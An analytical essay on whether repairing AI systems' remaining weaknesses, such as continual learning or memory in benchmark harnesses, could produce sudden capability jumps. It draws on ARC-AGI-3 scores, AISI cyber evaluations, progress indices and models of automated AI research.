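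Companies can also teach a model each skill before they release it. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on Patel's podcast that data on office tasks is so easy to collect that companies could automate most of those tasks within five years, even if AI made no other progress. Patel disagrees and thinks less than a quarter of office jobs would disappear in that case. If Bricken is right, most of the value will come one task at a time, and continual learning will add little more when it arrives.

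Companies are paying a whole industry to build practice environments in which models learn skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that this spending would be wasted if an AI that learns as people do were close, because it could pick up those skills by itself. The spending doesn't prove that such an AI is far off, since companies might be hedging. But teaching models these skills in advance leaves fewer for a later breakthrough to unlock.

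People also fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, which lets employers benefit from its strengths in the meantime. AI Impacts adds that something similar should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common and large discontinuities are rare, so uneven skills can't often cause large discontinuities. This is a good reason to start out sceptical of sudden gains, but it is weaker for abilities that a person can't make use of, such as a machine's speed, and for jobs where helping the AI takes as long as doing the work. Patel still pays a person to tidy up his transcripts, although a model can do it passably.

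### The next weak spot

Fixing one weakness may only reveal another. In the earlier example of a job with five skills, suppose two are weak, with success rates of 5% and 30%, while the other three have rates of 99%, 99% and 95%. The AI completes 1.4% of jobs. Raising the worst skill to 90% lets the AI complete 25%, and then raising the other weak skill to 90% lets it complete 75%. The gain comes in two steps, and after the first one the AI still fails at most jobs.

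With gates, the gains can come all at once. If a firm will use the AI only when it succeeds at least 70% of the time, the first repair changes nothing and the second releases all the gains. When an AI has many weak spots, progress can therefore look disappointing for years until the final repair looks like a sudden breakthrough. Having more weak spots delays the gains but doesn't always make them smaller.

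Mollick predicts "many lurches" rather than a single leap, because different weaknesses in AI block different jobs. Fixing one can let AI take on a whole line of work while others remain blocked. The weaknesses he listed in late 2025 included misreading medical images, agreeing with people in therapy who need to be challenged, and making up facts.

Some delays lie outside the AI. America's drug regulator needs people to review applications, so many promising new drugs arriving at once could just make the queue longer. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test and approve. Discovering it ten times faster shortens the total from ten years to 7.3. Factories are also slow, because someone has to build the machines before an AI's better design can produce anything. Office software has fewer such delays, and a company can update a model for millions of users in a day.

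### When would the jump be large?

These arguments suggest that a fix would cause a large jump if it removed the only remaining weak spot, nobody had a good workaround, it came all at once and users could adopt it quickly. Continual learning is the most useful test because so many people name it as the missing ability. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as one of the biggest obstacles to general-purpose AI, and reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with Patel about its importance. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has sounded more hopeful about a solution. Genewein and colleagues still listed the problem as open in 2026.

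Forgetting probably isn't the only weak spot. In a mid-2025 reply to Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that something other than forgetting was limiting AI in most useful tasks. In programming, for example, he said models couldn't match a person who had three hours, mostly because they were confused or bad at acting on their own. METR later found the best models well past that point on its software tasks. As these other limits ease, forgetting should account for a larger share of the remaining failures, so fixing it is more likely to produce a jump than it was when Greenblatt wrote. Recovering from mistakes and doing physical work are still separate problems, though.

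The workarounds do better in short jobs than in long ones, so continual learning should help least with brief, well-documented tasks and most with jobs that depend on months of experience, such as assisting a client who has never explained what they like.

Hardly anyone in this debate expects a complete fix to arrive all at once. Patel predicts "a broken early version" first, because companies have reasons to release any progress quickly. In December 2025 he expected them to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, with human-level learning perhaps another five to ten years away. If value rises over several years as the early versions improve, his "huge discontinuity" would be a steep climb rather than a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

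One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, replied to Patel with even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's 2032. But he also described a gradual route, in which companies retrain their models on recent work every week and later every day. Greenblatt sees the gap between people and models as one of degree. Models are worse at judging whether they have done something well, and they learn less from each attempt, but both abilities are improving.

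Even a crude ability to learn from work might have a large effect, because copies of an AI can share what they learn. Suppose each copy keeps only one in 50 of the lessons that a person would learn from the same work. If 1,000 copies share their lessons, together they learn 20 times as much as one person. Sharing helps with general skills, such as spotting a common error in tax returns, but not with one client's dislike of phone calls, because copies working for other clients can't use that information. General skills could therefore improve abruptly while the AI is still slow to learn what a particular office needs.

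Limited computing power could also slow the release. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected AI companies to use 10²⁷, or roughly 3,300 lifetimes' worth, in a single training run before long. If a model could learn as much as the best people do from the same amount of computing, companies would already have enough to make it vastly superhuman almost at once. But if a model needs far more computing than a brain to learn the same thing, companies will have to choose what to teach it.

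Adoption would probably be quick in ordinary office software, where customers already accept frequent updates. It would be slower wherever someone has to approve the system first. A hospital can test a fixed model before it lets doctors use it, but a model that learns from every patient may behave differently a week after passing the test.

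## What has happened when a weakness was fixed?

Developers have already fixed several weaknesses in AI systems, and each case gives some idea of how much existing ability a fix can release. An ideal test would fix one weak ability, change nothing else, and compare the result with the earlier trend. Real cases rarely meet this standard because companies usually improve many things at once.

### Slides that AI could plan but not draw

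In Mollick's slide-making example from One Useful Thing, the weak ability was drawing. He gave his book to Anthropic's Claude, which built the slides in code, and then to Google's NotebookLM, where a Gemini model plans the slides and Nano Banana Pro draws them. The second deck impressed him more, as did several he made from a research report.

Mollick's comparison changed the language model, the image generator and the way of building slides at once. Nano Banana Pro itself combines a better image model with a language model that directs it and looks up facts. Mollick credits the better images. That is plausible, but he didn't score the decks, so we don't know how far above trend they were. A better test would be to send the same outline to an old and a new image generator, then ask office workers which slides they would be willing to present.

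### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the games, reports that people can solve all of them, while the best AI in March 2026 scored about 0.5%.

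Scores then rose quickly under the test's standard conditions.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7%, up from a previous best of 30.2%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes an enormous jump from 7.8%, which was the score of OpenAI's previous model. Anthropic's Opus 5 came between the two. Six months of scores are too few to establish a trend, so the jump can't be meaningfully converted into years of earlier progress.

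The scoring also makes steady progress look steeper. For each level, the score is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the median number among the people who completed that level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as that gets only 25%. The game's total then gives level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. In a game with six levels, an AI that plays at the human pace but gets stuck scores 5% after one level, then 14%, 29%, 48%, 71% and finally 100%. A series of models that each got one level further would gain 10 points at the second level but 29 at the last.

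Before the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, expected AI to need many more actions than people even in games it could solve. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that was true only of brute-force methods. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Most of the difference between models therefore seems to come from whether they work out the rules.

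### The same model with a better memory

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to the games. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and each model must choose which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. When the record of a game grows too long, this harness condenses it so the model can still use its earlier work.

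| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. With effort held equal, the better memory added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter than it ever did with the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

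OpenAI had found the same weakness in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol was so bad at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see brief notes and its past moves, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

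OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and replaced the deleted moves with summaries. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. (People can average less than 100% because the standard for each level comes only from those who completed it.)

This pair of tests comes closest of all the cases here to isolating a cause, because the model and the games stayed the same and only the model's memory changed. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and it used the 25 games that anyone can practise on. ARC Prize ran its Astra tests on games it doesn't publish. *Schema* (2026) describes the benchmark's three sets and counts 55 of these unpublished games, plus another 55 for competitions.

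In both tests, though, Sol already had the ability to use earlier reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, so the standard conditions removed something Sol normally relies on. The gain is therefore an elicitation overhang, in which better software gets more out of an unchanged model. It still shows how much one missing function can hold back an otherwise capable system.

The repair didn't make Sol as good as Astra. With their reasoning preserved, Sol reached 38.3% and Astra nearly 100%, although on different sets of games. Sol must have had other weaknesses, and better notes can't be the only reason Astra scored higher. But Astra's notes were unusually good. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact shorthand for recording where objects were and which moves to make next. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win using only the notes it chooses to keep, so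 it treats the lower score as a measure of a real ability.

Other harnesses have raised scores just as much. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 without retraining, compared with an official score of 30.16%. TNW reports that Opus 5 also completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. These are the developers' own results, and a harness can supply more than memory. For example, when ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote a maze solver and a program to predict guards' movements, tools that the human testers didn't have.

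Poor perception may also have held models back. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026), an independent researcher, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. When the model received the grid as 4,096 numbers, it used between 200 and 300 actions and still failed. With a picture of the same grid, it needed 12 to 24 actions. With the picture, a description of the layout and the ability to write code, it needed six, compared with about ten for people. Banwait changed only the input between the first two versions, so their results are directly comparable, but he ran each version only once, on a level meant to be easy. OpenAI and Strands achieved their gains without pictures, so there must be more than one way to overcome the problem.

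Astra got better at these games without getting better at everything. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave it 61 on its general index at launch, the same as its predecessor, according to TNW. Astra invented fewer facts and did better at long office tasks, but it did worse on a test weighted towards economically important work. If working out unfamiliar rules had been the last weakness holding Astra back in most jobs, it should have improved much more widely. As ARC Prize points out, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

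### Earlier gains without retraining

Developers have made large gains before with unchanged or lightly retrained models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. It compared them by how many times as much computing power the initial training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model with a calculator does as well as one trained with five times the computing power but no calculator, the gain is 5.

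| Technique | Gain in equivalent training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | More than 20 times, on facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| Showing it a few solved examples | More than 26 times on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking it to think step by step | More than 9 times on many tests | 10 times higher |
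| Letting copies share work and learn from mistakes | More than 10 times on a programming test | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | More than 26 times on a mathematics test | 200 times higher |

Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training would, and any extra training they needed was typically less than 1% of the original amount. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure. The gains also apply to particular tasks, so a calculator that matches a 20-fold increase in training on arithmetic may not help a model write an essay.

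They also noticed that many of these techniques only start to work once a model is large enough. The overhang argument predicts this, since a search engine helps little if the model can't understand the results. The ARC-AGI-3 gains are newer evidence of the same kind, but they are measured in points on one test, so they can't be converted directly to the 2023 scale.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

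The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished all 32. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed 22 steps on average and finished all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts.

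AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version was also the first model to finish a second simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first attack in 3 of 10. None of the simulated networks had active defenders, so real attacks could be harder.

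In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than that trend predicted, and AISI doesn't know whether they are an isolated break or part of a faster trend. It also can't measure the gain well, because both models almost always succeeded at its longest tasks, and only six of those take a person eight hours or more.

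Nobody has identified a single weakness that Anthropic fixed. Mythos Preview was a new model, and many of its abilities may have improved together. With only ten attempts per version, the results also depend a lot on chance. If both versions of Mythos had a 45% chance of finishing each attempt, the newer one would still finish at least three more attempts than the older one in about one comparison out of eight.

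### How a small gain can look like a large one

A slight improvement at every step could explain these results, even if no existing strength was released. UC Today, a trade publication, reports that on AISI's short apprentice-level tasks, Mythos Preview did about as well as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. It stood out mainly when it had to complete many steps in a row.

If the 32 steps are independent, their success rates multiply, as in Kremer's theory. Finishing 30% of attempts then requires a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and finishing 60% requires about 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the finishing rate. On a five-step task, the same improvement would raise the finishing rate from 83% to 92%, which would attract much less attention.

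*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) states the relationship in general terms. For a model to complete H steps half the time, its success rate per step must be

p = 2^(−1/H)

For a model to have a 50% chance of completing two steps in a row instead of one, its success rate on each step has to rise from 50% to 71%. Going from 16 steps to 32 only requires a rise from 95.8% to 97.9%. Progress on single steps can therefore seem to be slowing just as the number of steps a model can complete in a row is growing fastest.

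AISI's averages allow a rough check of this explanation. If all 32 steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply a 95.3% success rate per step. It should then have finished about 22% of its attempts. It finished none out of ten, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time. Under the same assumptions, Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 steps, should have finished 46% of its attempts, but it finished 30%.

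Both models finished the attack less often than they would if every step were equally hard, although the numbers are too small to rule out equal difficulty. A few especially hard steps late in the attack would explain both results. If so, getting past one of them might look very much like fixing a weak spot. Researchers could test this by starting the models at different points in the attack and comparing how often they fail at each step.

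The assumption that a task consists of equal, independent steps fits other data reasonably well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need explained how models did on METR's research and engineering tasks. He took this as a sign that longer tasks have more parts, and that failing any one of them can make the whole task fail. In 2026 he concluded instead that the risk falls as a task goes on.

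*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates across different tasks can't show whether an agent's risk of failure falls as it works. If half of all tasks carried a 10% risk of failure in every hour and the other half a 60% risk, 65% of attempts would survive the first hour, 75% of those would survive the second, and 82% of the remainder would survive the third. The survival rate would rise only because most attempts at the riskier tasks had already failed. Repeated attempts at the same task, like AISI's, are more informative because they don't mix easy tasks with hard ones.

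### The trend across many tests

The most general fix on record was the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. Earlier language models were poor at solving unfamiliar problems, and GPT-4 scored zero on this ability in the ten-domain test. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 generate a long series of intermediate steps before they answer.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether progress had sped up on four measures of AI ability. Three of them, including METR's time horizons, improved two to three times as fast with reasoning models, after an initial jump. But those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI also notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer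 at about the same time, so the cause of the speed-up isn't fully isolated.

The size of the initial jump can be estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines at least four test scores for each model from a pool of more than three dozen tests. In September 2024, the trend line for older models stood at about 132.6, and the new line for reasoning models began at 137.3. Epoch AI puts the earlier rate at 6 points a year, so the 4.7-point jump equaled about nine months of progress. That is tiny by AI Impacts' standard, under which jumps of more than ten years' progress are rare, and the faster growth that followed has mattered more.

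Since then, the best score has risen steadily by about 14 points a year. An Epoch AI analysis with older data dates the change to April 2024, when the rate rose from 8 points a year to 15. The trend predicted a score of 165.3 for early September 2026, with a plausible range of 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch AI lists Astra at 167, 1.7 points above the trend, or about six weeks ahead of it. From GPT-5 to Astra, the best score rose by about 16 points a year.

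This is good evidence against a sudden jump in general ability, but a combined index can hide jumps in individual abilities. Between March and September 2026, the best ARC-AGI-3 score under standard conditions rose by 62 points, while the Epoch index rose by about 8 points, compared with the 7 its trend predicted. If 36 abilities went from useless to excellent one at a time, each in a single month, their average would rise smoothly for three years, but an employer waiting for one particular ability would still see a sudden change.

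### Crashing waves or a rising tide

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in ordinary work. The study, from the research group MIT FutureTech, tested whether AI suddenly becomes able to do tasks of a certain length (a crashing wave) or slowly gets better at tasks of every length (a rising tide). The researchers selected 6,648 tasks that involve a substantial amount of text work from an American government database of occupations. They turned these into 12,078 specific assignments and gave each one to five of 41 language models.

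People with experience of the work then scored the answers from 1 to 9 in over 60,000 evaluations. A score of 7 meant a manager could use the answer unchanged. The models reached that level 60% of the time, matched an average worker 49.7% of the time, and did better than one 27% of the time.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. If a model succeeds at 60% of tasks of a given length, it would succeed at about 53% of tasks that take a person ten times as long. For the software tasks in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the same change in length would lower the rate to about 34%. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% to 70% on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues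 expect success rates between 88% and 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, though they consider this a fast scenario.

Results from Mertens and colleagues also show why doubling times can mislead. They found that the length of task completed at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's figures. But success rates in their data fell slowly as tasks got longer, so a small rise in success corresponds to a huge increase in task length. If success rates had fallen as steeply as in METR's data, the same improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months. The researchers therefore prefer to report the change in success rates.

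The study is strong evidence of gradual progress in self-contained writing and analysis, at least up to late 2025. But it didn't test many of the weaknesses that could be holding AI back. Every assignment came with all the information the model needed, and answers were limited to 700 words. The models didn't have to open files, remember last month's instructions or go back to a client with questions. If fixing one of those weaknesses released a lot of ability, this kind of test wouldn't detect it.

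Steady progress on separate tasks can also lead to faster change in whole jobs. If a job consists of ten tasks that all have to succeed, and failures are independent, an AI with a 60% success rate on each task completes the job 0.6% of the time. At 70% it completes the job 3% of the time, at 88% it does so 28% of the time, and at 97% it does so 74% of the time. MIT FutureTech's April 2026 summary, *New MIT research overturns prior view*, mentions that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, even though it could do more than half of the separate tasks in the study.

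## Could fixing the last weaknesses speed up AI research itself?

AI research is also a job made up of many tasks, but its product is better AI. If AI systems could do the whole job, each improvement might speed up the next, a feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement. Fixing the last weak spots in AI's research ability could therefore have a large effect, because automated researchers might go on to fix AI's other weaknesses.

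In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop about automating AI research, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note that AI already plays a growing part in research at the leading companies. Some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. Whether they are right depends on which parts of research AI still does badly.

### Which parts of research can AI do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides research into six phases, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. The parts that matter most for finding weak spots are writing code, running experiments, choosing questions, judging results and getting computing time.

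AI is strongest at code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. On the least clearly specified programming tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76%, though a Claude model judged the results.

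AI is also very good at running experiments when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These multiples depend on how slow the original code was, so they don't show how much faster real training would become.

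An AI's ability to choose research questions is harder to measure. OpenAI reports that high-level planning made up very little of the text its coding agents produced for researchers in 2026. That could mean the agents plan badly, or that researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

Anthropic tested this more directly. It picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At those rates, a model would beat the researcher more often than not only if the researcher went wrong at over two-thirds of all moments.

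Even an AI with good research ideas depends partly on people to give it the computing time to test them. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up a system.

### Research marked by the original authors

The best independent test of judgement comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who invented a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an AI agent six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and web access. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

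The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They left more than half of their model budget unspent.

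The agents could recognise some of these problems. They sent drafts to other AI systems for review, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But the agents responded by adding caveats to their results, although they needed to design a better experiment. So they seem to be worse at knowing how to fix bad research than at spotting it.

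Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 next, so the results so far come from models that companies have since improved on.

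### What the companies' own figures measure

Anthropic's figures from September 2026 seem to show more advanced use of AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figures use a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, the "leads" level, AI can do most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured has reached AL5.

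Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. The share of work that AI leads can rise even if AI takes over none of the work people were doing. If a company's staff complete 100 projects and AI then leads 35 extra ones that nobody would have done before, AI leads 26% of the total. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, similarly objected to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs", because having AI changes what work a company does.

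According to OpenAI's data for the six months to July 2026, people stepped in at least once during more than half of its agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure leaves out failed tasks and tasks with unclear outcomes. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Under that definition, people still choose the research questions.

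Staff surveys are even less reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because research has found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

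Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's index, the company is far past that point if AL3 counts as "substantially" automated, but well short of it if AL4 is required.

### Why the last few per cent could matter most

Some people argue that full automation would matter far more than near-full automation, because human work would no longer limit the speed of research. Under Amdahl's law, even a small share of human work limits the total speed. The table compares research in which people still do 5% of the work, measured by how long it would take them, with research that AI does entirely.

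| Speed of the AI compared with people | Total speedup if people do 5% | Total speedup if AI does everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 | 10 |
| 100 times | 17 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 20 | 1,000 |

When people do 5% of the work, raising the AI's speed from 100 to 1,000 times theirs makes research only 17% faster, so a better AI does little to help build the next one. When AI does all the work, the same tenfold improvement makes research ten times faster, and the whole gain goes toward building the next AI. Anthropic expects that the pace would then depend on how much computing power is available and how quickly AI finds ways to use it more efficiently.

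At Anthropic, people's ability to review code already became a bottleneck as Claude began to write more of it. The company also has many more ideas for projects than it can pursue.

But the human share may not stay at 5%. If it shrinks gradually, much of the speedup will come before full automation, as in the earlier example of a 100-hour job. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking this possibility. The final step to full automation would bring a sudden jump in speed only if the remaining human work were hard to shrink, as choosing questions and deciding which results to trust could be.

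### Davidson's forecast and how it has fared

In 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, published a detailed model of this feedback. It ranks AI systems by the computing power used to train them, adjusted for improvements in software. In the model, progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. Davidson used it to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. His main estimate was about three years, with AI well beyond human level within another year.

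One of Davidson's examples shows why the pace could be so fast. If 20,000 researchers take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, one doubling takes 40,000 years of work. He assumed that a doubling would take 100 times as much work by the time AI reached human level, because the easier ideas would already have been found. But a company that had just trained such an AI might have enough computing power to run 100 million copies. If those four million years of work could be divided perfectly among the copies, they would finish in about two weeks.

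Parts of the forecast have proved too slow. Davidson guessed that investors would fully recognize AI's potential around 2034, and in his median scenario AI would do much of AI research by about 2040. But the total stock of AI chips is already growing about 3.3-fold a year, and AI was writing most of Anthropic's code by 2026. Nobody can yet check the three-year estimate, because there is no agreed way to tell when AI passes the 20% mark. Sarma and colleagues point out that influential models of this kind still lack independent validation.

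The model also puts every AI on a single scale, so more computing power brings an AI closer to doing every job it can't yet do. A jagged AI could be stuck at 90% of jobs for years because it lacks one ability, then quickly become able to do the rest once it gains that ability. Davidson's estimate of three years could therefore be too short or too long, even if his assumptions about computing power are correct.

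Steve Newman, who helped organise the *When AI Builds AI* workshop, expected a slower and messier process. His essay *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written in the GPT-4 period, describes a stage at which AI modestly exceeds people at almost all economically important tasks. He thought this stage would last for years, if not decades. AI would take on progressively harder engineering tasks, and complex, novel ones that need several levels of planning might come last.

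Newman explains why those tasks could also show the largest gains. A programmer who plans twice as many steps as necessary and takes twice as long on each one needs four times as long for the project. In a large project with more levels of planning, the losses multiply further. He couldn't say whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive at AI research, because that depends on how many breakthroughs people are missing in the data they already have.

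His essay is out of date on programming, where he thought AI couldn't yet compete with a competent person. But the order he predicted fits the results so far, since agents can now do the engineering for a research paper but still fail at planning the research.

### Experiments that no one can hurry

Even a brilliant researcher has to wait for experiments, and this waiting can almost eliminate the large difference in speed between near-full and full automation. For example, a project might need 100 hours of human work and 50 hours of waiting while computers train test models. If an AI that works 100 times as fast as people does 95 of the 100 hours of human work, the project takes about 56 hours, which is 2.7 times as fast. If the AI does the last five hours too, the project takes 51 hours, which is 2.9 times as fast.

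Good judgement could restore some of the lost speedup. If the AI chose its experiments so well that it needed only ten hours of computing, the project would take 11 hours, almost 14 times faster than the original. When computing power is scarce, the most valuable research skill is choosing which experiments to run, and the agents in the shadow evaluation were weak at this.

Research also isn't the only source of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips give 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and better software lets AI reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. Multiplied together, these give about 11 times as much effective computing power each year. If automated research doubled the rate of software progress but not the other two, effective computing power would grow about 34-fold a year. On the logarithmic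 scale normally used for such trends, that is only about 45% faster.

Nobody knows how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that one attempt to measure this was inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If that pattern has lasted, a shortage of chips would limit automated researchers mainly by limiting their experiments.

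### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training chips. In their basic model, software progress accelerates by itself if

d + r × c > 1

Here c is the percentage gain in AI's abilities from a 1% gain in software efficiency, r is how much faster researchers find new improvements when those abilities rise by 1%, and d measures how past discoveries affect new ones. In most industries d is well below 1 because ideas become harder to find. If d and c were both 0.5, for example, r would have to be greater than 1.

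They then make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, 9% per point would a little more than triple research productivity each year, while 15% would multiply it by seven.

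The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and those estimates may be too high. But the return seems to be increasing, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also argue that full automation would not guarantee one. Even fully automated research will slow down if new ideas become harder to find faster than AI improves at finding them.

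*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a threshold, like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's nuclear comparison, that AI passes when each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. The threshold isn't tied to a particular level of ability, so AI could pass it before progress looks unusually fast. Fast progress can also have other causes, such as heavy spending on chips.

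Uneven research ability could also produce a short burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and illustrate it with two processes that every AI needs. If each uses half the computing power and AI makes one 100 times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls by only 49.5%. Progress is rapid at first, then stalls until someone improves the other process. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

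### Would automated research fix everything else?

People who expect AI to advance quickly often assume that automated researchers would fix any remaining weaknesses. AI's record gives this assumption some support. Anthropic points out that models once struggled to explain jokes or work out what other people believe, then became good at both. It suggests that "research taste", the ability to judge which problems are worth pursuing, may improve in the same way. It also argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, a process that needs few brilliant ideas.

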